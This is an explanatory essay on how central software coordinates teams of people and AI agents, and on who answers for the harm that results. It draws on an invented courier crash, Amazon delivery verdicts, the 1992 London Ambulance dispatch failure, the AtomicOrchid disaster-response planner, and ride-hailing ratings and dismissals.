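# Coordinating a team of people through central software: agency, oversight and accountability

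## What a coordinating system does, and what it means to answer for the result

Central coordination software divides a job among the people in a group, or combines their separate judgments into one decision. Delivery companies use it to route drivers, ambulance services use it to choose which crew goes where, and online labour markets use it to split a large project into pieces that strangers can do. Foremen, dispatchers and committee chairs used to do this work. Some groups now also include AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. When a group works this way and somebody gets hurt, it is often hard to tell who caused the harm.

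An invented case shows the difficulty. At ten past three on a weekday, a courier drops off a parcel. Her phone shows the next stop, with a nine-minute deadline and a route down Mill Lane, a narrow road past a school. She would have chosen a longer way round, but she follows the route. A man steps out between two parked cars, and her van hits him and breaks his leg.

The app is the coordinator, the software that divides work among the members of a group or combines their judgments. The delivery company is the operator, which runs the coordinator and sets its goal, in this case to deliver as many parcels an hour as possible. The courier is a member, a person whose work the coordinator directs (an AI agent can be a member too). People would say "the app sent her", which combines the roles of the app and the company. Although nobody at the company picked Mill Lane that afternoon, people there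 chose the target from which the software worked out the route and the nine minutes.

### What the software can do

A coordinator's most visible job is allocation, which means deciding which member does which task, and when. For a large project, the software may work from a task graph, a diagram whose arrows show which tasks must be finished before others. The coordinator also controls what each member sees. It shows the courier one stop at a time, but not the forty others or why she was assigned this one.

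Researchers call the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers algorithmic management. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research and groups employers' practices into six mechanisms. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. The courier encounters all six through her phone. It recommends a route, restricts what she can see by hiding the list of stops, and records her position. Customers rate her, a high score earns her the better shifts, and the company replaces her if her score falls too low.

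Coordinators also combine judgments. Kellogg and colleagues describe crowds of workers who each label a single image, with an algorithm that joins the labels into a dataset. This requires an aggregation rule, which turns separate judgments into one group decision, and the choice of rule can change the result considerably. Suppose five depot managers estimate how many minutes a flooded road will stay closed, and answer 10, 10, 12, 15 and 60. The average is a little over 21 minutes, while the median is 12. If only the manager who answered 60 had gone to look at the road, using the median discards the best information in the group.

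None of this is wholly new. Managers assign work and monitor people, bureaucracies do it with job descriptions and forms, and markets do it with prices. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig (2022) groups machines, bureaucracies and markets together: people invented each of them to process more information than a single mind can hold, and each works by reducing the world to a few standard inputs, such as a price or an entry on a form. He names Uber as a hybrid of them, and the courier's app is another. It offers her a job for a fee, as a market would. But like a boss, the company sets the fee, controls who sees the offer and marks her down for declining offers.

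The differences are partly of degree. Kellogg and colleagues find that algorithmic systems can be more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque than earlier workplace technology. A supervisor with thirty drivers sees each of them for a few minutes a day, whereas a phone can record the whole shift. But a supervisor who hears that a lane is full of children can change the route, while an app can take account of the children only if somebody built a way to report them. The contrast is weaker for opacity. Danzig points out that people have long experienced some government offices, such as those that handle immigration or security clearances, as black holes, and that they routinely put up with unpredictable stock markets. He suggests that organisations control learning machines roughly as they control junior officials, with probation, audit and the threat of removal, instead of testing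 them once and then leaving them unsupervised.

### Agency and oversight

Agency is a member's ability to understand, choose, refuse or change what he or she does. It comes in degrees. The courier could have refused the job or ignored the route, since she was the one driving. But she did not know why the software routed her down the lane, and she would have lost some of next week's shifts if she had refused.

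In *Designing Responsibility*, an essay on large organisations, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) takes up the old question of how much that pressure excuses. He borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, although he did not set the options. Thompson argues that people with few options still bear some responsibility, but that anyone who blames them must state which alternatives were realistically open. The courier could take a slower road and get a worse score, or use the lane.

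AI agents can choose and revise their own steps, sometimes with more latitude than the courier has. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, observe that human teammates are restrained by shared norms and the prospect of having to answer for themselves, and that AI agents are not restrained in the same way. A model update can also change an agent's behavior from one week to the next.

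Oversight is the ability of someone outside the coordinator to see what it does and to correct or stop it. In AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a human in the loop approves each decision before anyone acts on it, and a human on the loop monitors the system as it runs. The person on the loop may step in, but the system does not wait for her approval. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a US policy that forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

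The labels are a poor guide to how much the person can really do. Suppose the delivery company runs 200 vans and each receives a new instruction every six minutes, or 2,000 instructions an hour in total. A dispatcher in the loop would have 1.8 seconds for each, enough to press a button but not to look at a street. On the loop, she would watch 200 dots on a map and could halt any van, but only if she noticed the trouble and had more than a dot to go by. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, uses a separate term, "over the loop", for someone with strategic oversight who may have less information or less power to intervene. Lou and colleagues worry that people and an AI agent may share the same picture of a task while the people lose any real oversight of it, because the agent keeps revising its plan. They have not tested this theory by experiment, but the dispatcher watching her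 map could have the same problem.

### Cause, moral responsibility, accountability, liability

Four claims can be made about anyone involved in the accident, and one can be true of a person without the others being true.

The weakest claim is that somebody helped to cause the injury. The usual test is whether the injury would have been avoided if that person had acted differently. The courier's turn into the lane, the company's choice of target and the injured man's step into the road all meet this test. A familiar excuse is that if this courier had declined the job, the app would have offered it to another, who would have driven down the same lane. Thompson rejects the excuse because every courier in the queue could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. He instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient act to take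 its place.

Moral responsibility, which means being a proper target of blame or credit, requires more than that. On the standard view, as Thompson sets it out, the person must also not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion, though ignorance is no excuse for someone who was negligent or deliberately avoided finding out. The manager who set the deadlines had never heard of Mill Lane, but that hardly excuses him. He needed to foresee only that drivers short of time would hurry and that some of them would hit people, not that it would happen on this road to this man. He may well deserve more blame than the woman who was driving.

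Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The company is accountable to the city's licensing committee if the committee summons its head of operations, asks why vans go past a school at closing time, and can suspend its permit. Publishing its routing code would not make the company accountable. Bovens counts transparency only as a precondition, because openness by itself does not oblige any particular forum to look. The app's log of the journey is useful evidence, but it is not a justification either.

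Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm or bear a penalty. If the courier is an employee, the company will usually owe the man compensation for her careless driving, even if nobody else at the company did anything wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If she is an independent contractor, the company usually isn't vicariously liable, so the parties argue over how closely the company controlled her.

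Juries have had to settle that dispute. In 2022 a van driver who delivered for Amazon through a contractor, Fly Fella Logistics, stopped in a Georgia street and waved four children across. According to Trial Magazine's *Negligent training of Amazon delivery driver* (2024), three crossed on foot, and the van hit the fourth, an eight-year-old on an electric bike, as the driver began to accelerate. The jury set the damages at $16.2 million and put 85% of the fault on Amazon, 10% on the driver's side and 5% on a neighbour who had agreed to watch the boy. The family's lawyer, Michael Goldberg, concludes in ABA Journal's *Lawsuits involving Amazon drivers have brought multimillion-dollar verdicts* that technology can control a worker as much as a manager can.

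The verdict supports something narrower. Crisco (2024), in *$16.2M Verdict Wraps Trial Against Amazon Logistics Over Delivery Van Crash*, reports that the 85% rested on a claim of negligent training. The finding about control did a smaller job, which was to make Amazon liable for the driver's 10% as well. Nor does the verdict reveal what Amazon paid, since the two sides had made a confidential agreement to cap and floor the sum before the trial, and the case then settled. Amazon has since given ground elsewhere. Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026) records that Amazon Logistics, after first denying that it had to answer for a contractor's driver, accepted "agency liability" for a head-on collision. ("Agency" there has its legal sense, acting on another's behalf.)

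### Three ways that blame goes astray

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone to blame when many people each contributed a little. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in the modern state, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for its results. The delivery company has the same problem on a smaller scale. One engineer set the assumed speed for narrow roads, a product manager shortened the deadlines, and somebody in support closed two earlier complaints about Mill Lane. One could blame the company as a whole, since companies are a standard example of a group agent, an organised group that forms judgments and acts on them as one. Thompson is willing to fine organisations, whether or not they count as moral agents, but he thinks that blaming only the organisation condemns or excuses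 all its members alike. He would hold individuals to account more strictly than people usually do, though he concedes that their separate faults may not add up to the size of the harm. Philosophers have since worked out formal ways to divide responsibility in such cases. Thompson's remedy is to appoint overseers in advance to watch the organisation's structure and get its defects fixed, and to blame them if they fail to. The overseers need to know the organisation well and be independent of it, and he admits that these two requirements tend to conflict.

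A responsibility gap is a different problem, which arises when harm is done through a machine and no person seems fairly to blame, however few people were involved. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that the user of a machine answers for what it does while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not. The rule assumes that somebody can predict the machine, and a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory breaks that assumption. His example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. The courier's app may have learned in a similar way that Mill Lane was quick. Matthias rejects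 the solution of having an expert check every output, because if experts were available for that, nobody would need the machine. He mostly treats moral blame and legal liability together, but his argument is weaker for the law, since vicarious liability has never required the employer to predict the employee. Even for moral blame, Thompson's standard requires only that the company should have expected mistakes of this kind, and a company that lets software learn routes from the speed of its drivers probably should.

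A moral crumple zone is a person who is wrongly blamed, or blamed too much, for the failure of a system over which they had little control. Elish (2019) coined the term in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver, the nearest "human operator" protects the technology by taking the blame. By "human operator" she means the person at the controls, not the organisation that runs the system. Her leading case is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the staff had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the staff made the accident worse, but she thinks the account should also include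 the designers of the control room and the managers who had let a known pipe problem run for weeks. Because she chose famous accidents, her paper shows how blame can shift down to operators but not how often it does. The Georgia jury put most of the blame on Amazon, though the courier is still the person the police find in Mill Lane when they arrive.

### Five questions

Five questions help to separate these matters in any group that works through a coordinator.

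1. Who set the goal? For the courier it was the company, when it chose parcels per hour.
2. Who divided the work? The software did, by rules that the company's staff had written or had allowed it to learn.
3. Could a member refuse? She could, at a price in future shifts, and the size of that price is part of the answer.
4. Who could see what was happening, and stop it? The dispatcher could halt the van but saw only a dot. The courier saw the lane.
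5. Who answered for the result? Someone may have paid, someone may have had to explain, and someone may have taken the blame in the local paper. These need not be the same person.

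## Software that sends out emergency crews

Ambulance controllers do a simple form of allocation when they decide which crew goes to which call. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Given the travel time from every crew to every call, the task is to pair crews with calls so that the total travel time is as small as possible.

| | Call 1 | Call 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
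| Crew B | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |

The obvious rule is to take the calls in order and send the nearest free crew to each. Crew A then reaches call 1 in 4 minutes and crew B reaches call 2 in 12, for a total of 16 minutes. If the crews swap, crew A reaches call 2 in 5 minutes and crew B reaches call 1 in 6, for a total of 11. Caller 2 gets help seven minutes sooner, and caller 1 waits two minutes longer.

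Let $t_{ij}$ be the travel time from crew $i$ to call $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if that crew takes that call and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the $x_{ij}$ that minimize total travel time, $\sum t_{ij}x_{ij}$, sending one crew to each call and no crew to two calls at once. Ten crews and ten calls allow 3,628,800 plans, but standard methods find the best one without checking them all. Ride-hailing and delivery apps match drivers to jobs in a similar way.

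The swap is a bad idea if caller 1 is having a heart attack and caller 2 has a broken wrist, but a plain sum of minutes doesn't reflect that difference in urgency. The operator could count each of caller 1's minutes $w$ times. The weighted total is then $4w + 12$ for sending the nearest crew and $6w + 5$ for the swap, so the swap is worse when $w$ is above 3.5. An operator who cared only about the longest wait would choose the swap (6 minutes against 12), while one who only had to reach every call within 14 minutes would have no reason to prefer either plan. The operator's choice of objective, made long before anyone calls, therefore determines which caller waits longer.

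The example also assumes that both calls have already come in. If call 2 arrives a minute after call 1, crew A is already on the road and somebody has to turn it round. The travel times are estimates, based on a record of where the crews are and whether they are free. If the record puts crew A in the wrong street, the plan will be wrong and the arithmetic won't reveal the error.

### London, October 1992

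In 1992 the London Ambulance Service covered about 600 square miles and took between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Its controllers had always worked on paper. A call taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. An allocator for one of the city's three divisions then picked an ambulance, using notes of each crew's last report, and a dispatcher telephoned the station or had a colleague radio the crew. The service often missed the national standards, which allowed three minutes for this process and 14 minutes from the call to the ambulance's arrival.

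Managers at the London Ambulance Service wanted software to do most of the work of sending out ambulances. The fullest account of what happened is the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), which an outside team wrote for the regional health body that oversaw the service. Under the new system, the call taker typed in the details and the computer looked up the address. Tracking equipment reported each ambulance's position, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal in the cab to report what stage of a job they had reached. The software then proposed the nearest free ambulance. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the incident, the call taker could accept the proposal and send it at once. A human allocator got involved only when no ambulance was that close. No other emergency service in Britain had tried to automate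 so much, and the managers planned to switch from paper to the full system in one step.

They expected an impartial computer always to send the best crew. But the software could have fallen short of the best plan even with a perfect record of the fleet, because sending the nearest crew to each call in turn is the rule that lost 16 minutes in the example above. The inquiry team did not raise this. It was concerned that the software needed an almost perfect record, and the actual record was far from perfect.

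Messages got lost in radio black spots, and the channels jammed at shift changes, when all the crews logged on together. Crews busy with a patient pressed the wrong button or didn't press one at all. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. A mistake in a formula from the tracking company made the software miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, and nobody fixed it until October 1992. The team believed that errors like these in the record caused most of the bad allocations, and that faults in the routine that chose the ambulance caused fewer.

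For most of that year the errors did limited damage because people caught them. The service had introduced the software piecemeal since January, with paper copies as a back-up. Each division's allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher, and staff could correct a vehicle's status by hand or override the computer's choice. At seven in the morning on Monday 26 October, managers rearranged the control room, removed the paper, separated the allocators from the radio operators, merged the three divisions into one and had staff use only the computer's proposals. Eighty-one known faults were still open that day, and the service itself had classed two of them as causing severe degradation of service.

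The early morning was quiet and staff coped. As calls increased, errors began to cause further errors. If an ambulance had dealt with a patient but its status messages had not got through, the computer still listed it as busy and sent another from further away to the next call, which left fewer ambulances for the call after that. The computer also put the finished job back on the list of calls that needed attention and generated an exception message, a warning that a person had to clear by hand. Uncleared exception messages generated more of them. They scrolled off the top of the screen, and the growing queue slowed the computer down. The shortage of ambulances also slowed it, because searching over longer distances took more processing. At one stage somebody cleared the whole queue to speed things up, which probably left more incidents with no ambulance.

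Two other feedback loops involved people. Patients rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and the extra calls raised the average wait for an answer to about ten minutes. Crews were also arriving late, or after another crew, and facing an angry public. The inquiry team thought that frustration may have led some crews to press the buttons out of order or send a different vehicle from the one the computer had picked, either of which would have made the record less accurate. Crews used to sort out such confusion by radio, but the instruction that Monday was to keep voice traffic to a minimum. According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, some ambulances took several hours to arrive.

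Much of the overload was a result of the breakdown. According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority report, the ambulances carried fewer emergency patients on both days than the October average, and most of the extra calls were duplicates or came from people asking about an ambulance they had already requested. These figures do not support the suggestion by the service's managers that the two days had been unusually busy. On the Wednesday, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, blamed "exceptional circumstances", according to Parliament's official record, Hansard (1992).

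The service went back to a half-manual system on the Tuesday afternoon, and it worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, the computer crashed. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that took up a little memory every time an ambulance went out and never released it. The back-up server did not take over, because nobody had set it up or tested it for the half-manual system. Staff listened to the voice tapes to check that they had missed no calls, went back to pen and paper, and got through the night with little disruption. The October failure was worse, but the team found that the system then "did what it had been designed to do", so checking only that the computer was running would not have revealed the problem.

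### What the crews and controllers had lost

Before the software came in, an ambulance station could decide which of its crews to send. The managers considered this an outdated habit and expected the software to end it. They had a point, because a station can choose only among its own crews, and another station's crew may be closer to the patient. The inquiry team thought the design hard to fault in an ideal world and advised the service to keep planning for a computer system.

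But the new rule had drawbacks that travel time did not measure. It sent crews further and further from their base, into districts they did not know, and gave them a longer drive home at the end of the shift. Crews also no longer talked to a controller, to whom they could have mentioned these problems.

Stations could still disobey by sending a different ambulance, and crews by failing to set off or leaving a button unpressed. But the software had no way to accept a refusal or a swap as legitimate. If a station sent a different crew because the first was exhausted, the control room got an exception message, just as it did when somebody got into the wrong vehicle by mistake. The team described the system as an operational "straitjacket", and called the managers misguided or naive to think that a computer could change working habits by itself.

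The controllers' loss did more immediate harm. They had been the ones who noticed when an ambulance was not where the screen showed it, and the new layout took away the colleagues, paper and radio contact that had helped them notice. A call taker still had to accept each proposed dispatch, so there was formally a human in the loop, but she had no independent way of knowing where the ambulances were.

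The team recommended bringing automation back in a different order. First, staff would use the computer to take calls and find addresses, but would choose ambulances using printed slips. Next, the computer would also supply reliable ambulance positions, and people would still choose. The radio operator would announce each choice on an open channel, in case a nearer crew was about to come free. The software would propose ambulances only after that, and at first a human allocator would make the final choice. Call takers would act on the proposals directly only when everyone had total confidence in them, and only if the ambulance was no more than about ten minutes away.

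### Who answered for it

This was a problem of many hands, and the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry went through a good number of them.

- The chief executive set the budget and the deadline without discussing either with the service's board. Management consultants had advised that even a ready-made system would take 19 months, and more for a new one. Managers ignored or rejected this advice.
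- The project team gave the board a misleading impression of the software supplier's experience, and did not show it references that raised doubts about the firm.
- The supplier, a small company called Systems Options, was out of its depth and careless about testing. The inquiry team added that no software house could have delivered a workable system in the time.
- The purchasing rules favoured the cheapest tender. The winning bid was £937,463, about £700,000 below the next, and the team found no sign that anyone had asked why.
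- The board did not receive enough information to supervise the managers, and did not seem to have gone looking for it.
- The regional authority raised concerns throughout 1992 and accepted "fairly bland assurances" each time. It never commissioned an independent review.

The managers claimed that ambulance crews were sabotaging the system. The team found no direct evidence of sabotage, only circumstantial evidence of some misuse. It judged this misuse to be at most one of many causes, and probably no greater a problem than the faulty radio transmission. If people had accepted the managers' explanation, the crews would have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

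The authority that commissioned the inquiry was also one of the bodies it examined, which is a reason for some caution. The three members came from outside the authority: the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator. They criticised the authority, though more gently than they criticised the managers, and acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight.

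The board's chairman, Jim Harris, resigned as the report came out. Learning on Screen's *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993) summarises a radio interview in which he accepted responsibility for the board's failure to deliver. He argued that the board had still acted properly, because it had questioned the managers and they had assured it that the system and the staff were ready. Harris was accountable in Bovens's sense, because he explained himself and faced a consequence, although he denied personal fault. His denial is only partly convincing. The board did ask questions, but it kept accepting reassurance about a project with visible problems, and Thompson's standard does not excuse ignorance caused by negligence. Bottomley told the Commons that the report had found "a series of failures on all sides" (Hansard, 1993), which was true but did not single anyone out.

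It is still unclear whether anybody died because of the delays. Press reports suggested as many as 20 deaths, and a trade union, NUPE, wrote that the untested computer had led directly to patients dying. The inquiry team replied that only a coroner could decide this, and that in 26 cases since November 1991 no coroner had blamed the service for a death. This does not show that the delays caused no deaths, because a coroner can decline to blame the service without ruling out that a faster ambulance would have made a difference.

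The government put a further £14.8 million into the London Ambulance Service for 1994–95, according to Hansard (1994). The service went on to rely on dispatch software, which still fails at times. The service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) covers one such failure. The service was then taking 1.6 million calls a year and had contingency plans for losing its computers.

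### A planner that takes no for an answer

Two decades after the London failure, British researchers were working on coordination software designed to handle disagreement from the people it coordinates. *Human-Agent Collectives* (Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, 2014) uses its title term for systems in which people and software agents work together and take turns leading. In the paper's imagined disaster, responders, local volunteers and drones register what they can do and which tasks they would like. A person or a software agent drafts a plan. The responders accept it, adjust it or ask for a larger change, and the software replans until they agree. During the work, human coordinators may rely on the software when hundreds of people are involved, and take over when they see that its estimate of a team's tiredness is wrong.

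*Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, 2016) tested a small part of this idea with AtomicOrchid, a game that people play outdoors with smartphones. In the story, a satellite carrying radioactive fuel has crashed in a suburb, and the players must move people and supplies to safety before a simulated, invisible radioactive cloud covers the area. Each player is a medic, a fire-fighter, a soldier or a transporter, and each rescue needs a particular pair, such as a medic and a fire-fighter for an injured person or a soldier and a transporter for general supplies. Players start with up to 100 points of health and lose them faster where the radiation is stronger. At the highest level they lose two points a second, so a player with 100 points would last 50 seconds.

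The planner has to choose both teams and tasks while allowing for a drifting cloud and players who may be slow. The researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the game, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and the reward. The value of a plan in any state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the states that may follow. A rescue earns a reward, serious harm to a player brings a penalty, and every action carries a small penalty for effort. Eight players and 17 tasks on the game's grid give more than $2 \times 10^{400}$ possible states, which is too many to solve exactly, so the planner looks for an approximate solution.

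1. It lists every team that could do each task. With two players of each type, there are four possible pairs for every target.
2. It estimates what each team is worth at each task by simulating the rescue many times, including what the players might do afterwards, and averaging the results.
3. It picks the combination of teams and tasks with the highest total value. If $v(C_{jk})$ is the value of team $k$ at task $j$, and $x_{jk}$ is 1 when the planner chooses that team and 0 otherwise, it maximises $\sum x_{jk}\,v(C_{jk})$. No task gets more than one team, and no player is in two teams.
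4. It works out a route for each player that avoids the worst of the radiation.

The third step is like the ambulance problem, except that the planner assigns teams rather than crews and judges plans by value rather than minutes. The objective matters here too. Harm to a player counts against a plan, so the planner will reject a rescue that is too dangerous, which hurts whoever is waiting for help.

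Each player then gets a message with a target, a teammate and a rough direction, and can accept or reject it with a tap. If a medic rejects a task, the planner removes every team that includes her from the options for that task and solves the problem again. That leaves two of the four possible pairs, both with the other medic. The original fire-fighter may get a new partner or a different job. The method can also give extra weight to teams of people who like working together.

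A human commander at headquarters sees the whole cloud on a map, while each player has only a reading for their own location. The planner sends instructions to the players without the commander's approval, which puts the commander on the loop. She can look up who has which task, message everyone, and tell players to do something different.

### What happened in the field

Ramchurn and colleagues recruited 24 people, mostly students, and paid them £15 each. They ran three sessions with eight different players in each, one without the planner and two with it. Each session lasted 30 minutes on a site 400 metres square. The targets and the movement of the cloud were the same each time, though the paper gives the number of targets as 20 in one place and 16 in another. A different member of the research team acted as commander in each session.

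| | Without planner | With planner, first session | With planner, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average health at the end | 40 | 91 | 72 |
| Lowest health at the end | 0 | 64 | 41 |

Without the planner, the commander sent 43 instructions about who should do what. The players discussed only 15 of them, and only two led to a rescue. The players initiated the other six rescues themselves. People misread messages or got confused, and the commander complained afterwards of having too much to keep track of.

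The players accepted 24 of the planner's 52 task instructions and completed 15 of those. They rejected 11, and either gave no answer or could not agree on the other 17, though they still completed six of those 17. Every rejection came when the planner tried to split up an existing team or pair players who were far apart. The proposed teammates were on average 86 metres apart in rejected instructions and 12 metres apart in accepted ones. In nine of the 11 cases, the players got a task that suited their existing team after one refusal, and in the other two they had to refuse twice.

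Most of the commanders' messages in these two sessions were warnings about the cloud. Only 16 of their 68 instructions were about who should do which task. Six of these repeated what the planner had sent, five added to it and five overrode it. In one case, the planner had calculated that the cloud would reach a target before the players could. The commander sent them anyway, and they got there in time because the planner had underestimated how fast they could run.

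These results are encouraging, but they rest on one session without the planner and two with it. The researchers say they were after insight, not statistical significance. A different group of players or a better commander could account for a gap of three or four rescues. The comparison also changed both who gave the instructions and how they were delivered. The planner's instructions arrived as a personal task with an accept button, while the commander had to type into a shared chat. Some of the improvement may have come from the new format, which could be tested by running the game again with a human commander who sends the same task messages.

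The group soon moved on from replanning after each rejection, its first way of handling refusals, which Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015) call naive and inefficient in *Agile planning for real-world disaster response*. The AtomicOrchid results suggest that this method falls short because the planner receives a refusal without the reason for it. If a player rejects a task because the teammate is too far away, the next plan may pair him with the same distant person for another task. *A disaster response system based on human-agent collectives* describes HAC-ER, a larger system that combines people, robots and software. Its developers worked on it with experts and volunteers in design workshops, laboratory studies and field trials.

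### Refusals and records

In London, a crew that departed from the computer's plan created an error that someone else had to correct. In AtomicOrchid, the planner treated a refusal as ordinary input and could usually give the player another task. This gave team members more agency. It also helped the coordinator, because refusals provided information about tiredness, distance and loyalty that nobody had put into the model.

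It would be harder to offer ambulance crews the same freedom. Players lost nothing by turning down a task, and no real patient was waiting. If both medics refuse an injured person, no valid pair is left. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that too many rejections can leave the planner with no solution, and suggest that a human should step in and press players to justify their refusals. They also point out that soldiers and fire-fighters may have been trained to obey orders, while medics and transport workers often have not. London's crews had no button for refusing a job or giving a reason. An ambulance service could reasonably let a crew refuse when it is exhausted or knows that the road is closed, and ask for the reason each time.

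The London service had voice tapes and a numbered log of software faults, with 1,513 entries by 26 October, but the supplier often changed the program at a user's request without using the log. Managers cared most about whether crews were sabotaging the system. The evidence from the dispatches could not settle this, because a status message was missing whether the crew had never sent it or the radio had lost it.

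AtomicOrchid's computers stored every player's position and health, every message and the status of every task, with the time, so the researchers could count five overrides and 11 refusals. Jennings and colleagues want any human-agent collective to keep a similar record of where each piece of information came from, who or what was responsible for it and how they produced it. They concede that the record will have gaps, because human activity is hard to capture and messages arrive out of sync. Even in the game, the researchers needed more than 20 hours of video to understand how players had handled their instructions. A log that names the person who refused can help an inquiry, but a manager who wants to punish refusals could use it just as well.

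Jennings and colleagues leave open who, or what, should ultimately be responsible for what a collective does. Even a good record would leave much undecided, as the example of the commander who sent players towards the cloud shows. If the players had run a little slower, the log would have shown that the planner had predicted they would arrive too late and that the commander sent them anyway. Somebody would still have had to judge whether that was reckless, given the information the commander had and the planner lacked.

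## Ride-hailing and delivery apps that assign, rate and dismiss

Players in AtomicOrchid could turn down a task without penalty. A driver for a ride-hailing company such as Uber can also turn down a job, but the software that offers it also influences what she earns and may later shut her out of the app. She may never deal with a manager. Lindsey Cameron, who studies management at the University of Pennsylvania, told Knowledge at Wharton that she drove part-time for three years and never spoke to an Uber employee.

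### One trip through the software

When a passenger orders a car, the software chooses a driver. Uber calls its method batched matching. According to ComplyCloud, which sells compliance software, the system groups the nearest drivers and passengers and finds the best match within the group. Ambulance controllers face the same assignment problem, but with a different objective. By the time a driver sees a trip on her phone, the software has already ruled out the other trips she could have taken, and she never finds out what they were.

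The offer comes with a countdown, usually of about 15 seconds. The details shown have varied by city and over time. For a long time Uber did not reveal the destination until the driver had picked up the passenger, but in many places it now shows the fare and a rough destination in advance. If the fare is £9, the passenger is six minutes away and the trip takes 18 minutes, the driver earns £22.50 an hour before costs. If the trip ends in a suburb where nobody needs a car and she has to drive back empty for 12 minutes, that falls to £15 an hour. She can tell these trips apart in advance only if she can see the destination, and even then she has a few seconds to do the sum, possibly while driving.

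Uber's software sets the price of a trip before it starts, which the company calls upfront pricing, and the driver cannot negotiate it. She can wait for a better offer, drive to a district where high demand has raised prices, or go home. Some drivers decline several rides in a row hoping to force prices up, Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton. These are real choices, but the company sets the terms of each one, and a driver who declines a £9 trip doesn't know what the next offer will be.

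After each ride, the passenger rates the driver out of five stars. Suppose a company averages a driver's last 100 ratings and removes anyone below 4.6. If a driver with an average of 4.7 gets three one-star ratings instead of three five-star ones, her average drops to 4.58 and she is removed. The passengers may have been angry about the traffic, or about a price she did not set.

The software is also used to detect fraud. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, published by CNA, Reuters reports that Uber suspended some drivers when its systems classified them as having taken needless detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. The countdown, price and rating put pressure on drivers' choices, but a suspended driver has no choices to make because no more offers arrive.

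Delivery companies can use scores in the same way. An opinion piece in The Contrarian retells the story of Stephen Normandin, who delivered parcels for Amazon in Phoenix for almost four years with excellent ratings. In August 2020 his managers began giving him stops before dawn at locked apartment complexes, and at delivery lockers that would not open. His ratings fell while he spent half an hour at a time on Amazon's support line. A few weeks later he received a letter dismissing him for low efficiency, and his manager had no part in the decision. This is mostly Normandin's account, as told to Bloomberg. If it is right, the software may have measured his delays accurately but attributed them to the wrong cause.

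### Why many drivers like the work

*The Making of the Good Bad Job* (Cameron, 2024), which draws on a seven-year study of ride-hailing, finds that many drivers like the work and feel that it gives them choice. Cameron attributes this to the many small decisions they make, such as whether to log on, where to wait and which trip to take. Each decision is narrow, but drivers face a new one every few minutes.

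Cameron identifies two sets of tactics among drivers. Some drivers generally follow the app's nudges, while others manipulate the system's inputs, for instance by declining rides to change the price. She finds that both groups come to see themselves as skilful and put their effort into what the company wants. Even a driver who thinks she is beating the app stays online, which is one of the company's main aims. Cameron calls the work a "good bad" job because she thinks the sense of choice can hide deeper problems with it.

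Drivers who hate the work can leave, which may explain some of the liking among those who stay. But drivers also have good reason to like it. A parent can stop at three o'clock to collect a child, which many employees can't do. Drivers have a good deal of agency over their hours but very little over the rules, such as the fare formula or the rating at which they lose their account. In *Selling the self*, Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) look at how platforms recruit people with stories of self-empowerment and entrepreneurship. They write that many of the workers describe lives quite unlike that of a flourishing entrepreneur.

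### What happens when a machine hands out the work

Clean experiments on software management are hard to run in ride-hailing, because the same app assigns, rates and dismisses drivers, and easier to run in a warehouse. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose warehouse staff collect goods from the shelves according to a pick list. The researchers randomly assigned half the workers to scan a bar code and get their lists from a machine that ostensibly relied on an algorithm. The other half got their lists from a person who was secretly following the same algorithm. The researchers collected performance data on 4,486 lists, according to WashU Olin, a business school.

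McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that workers thought a machine assigned tasks more fairly than a person did, and that they worked between 15.56 and 17.86 percent more efficiently when the machine assigned them. A second field experiment with different workers gave the same main results. Bai attributes the gain to the feeling of fairness, since workers assumed that a machine would not have favourites, as a person handing out lists might.

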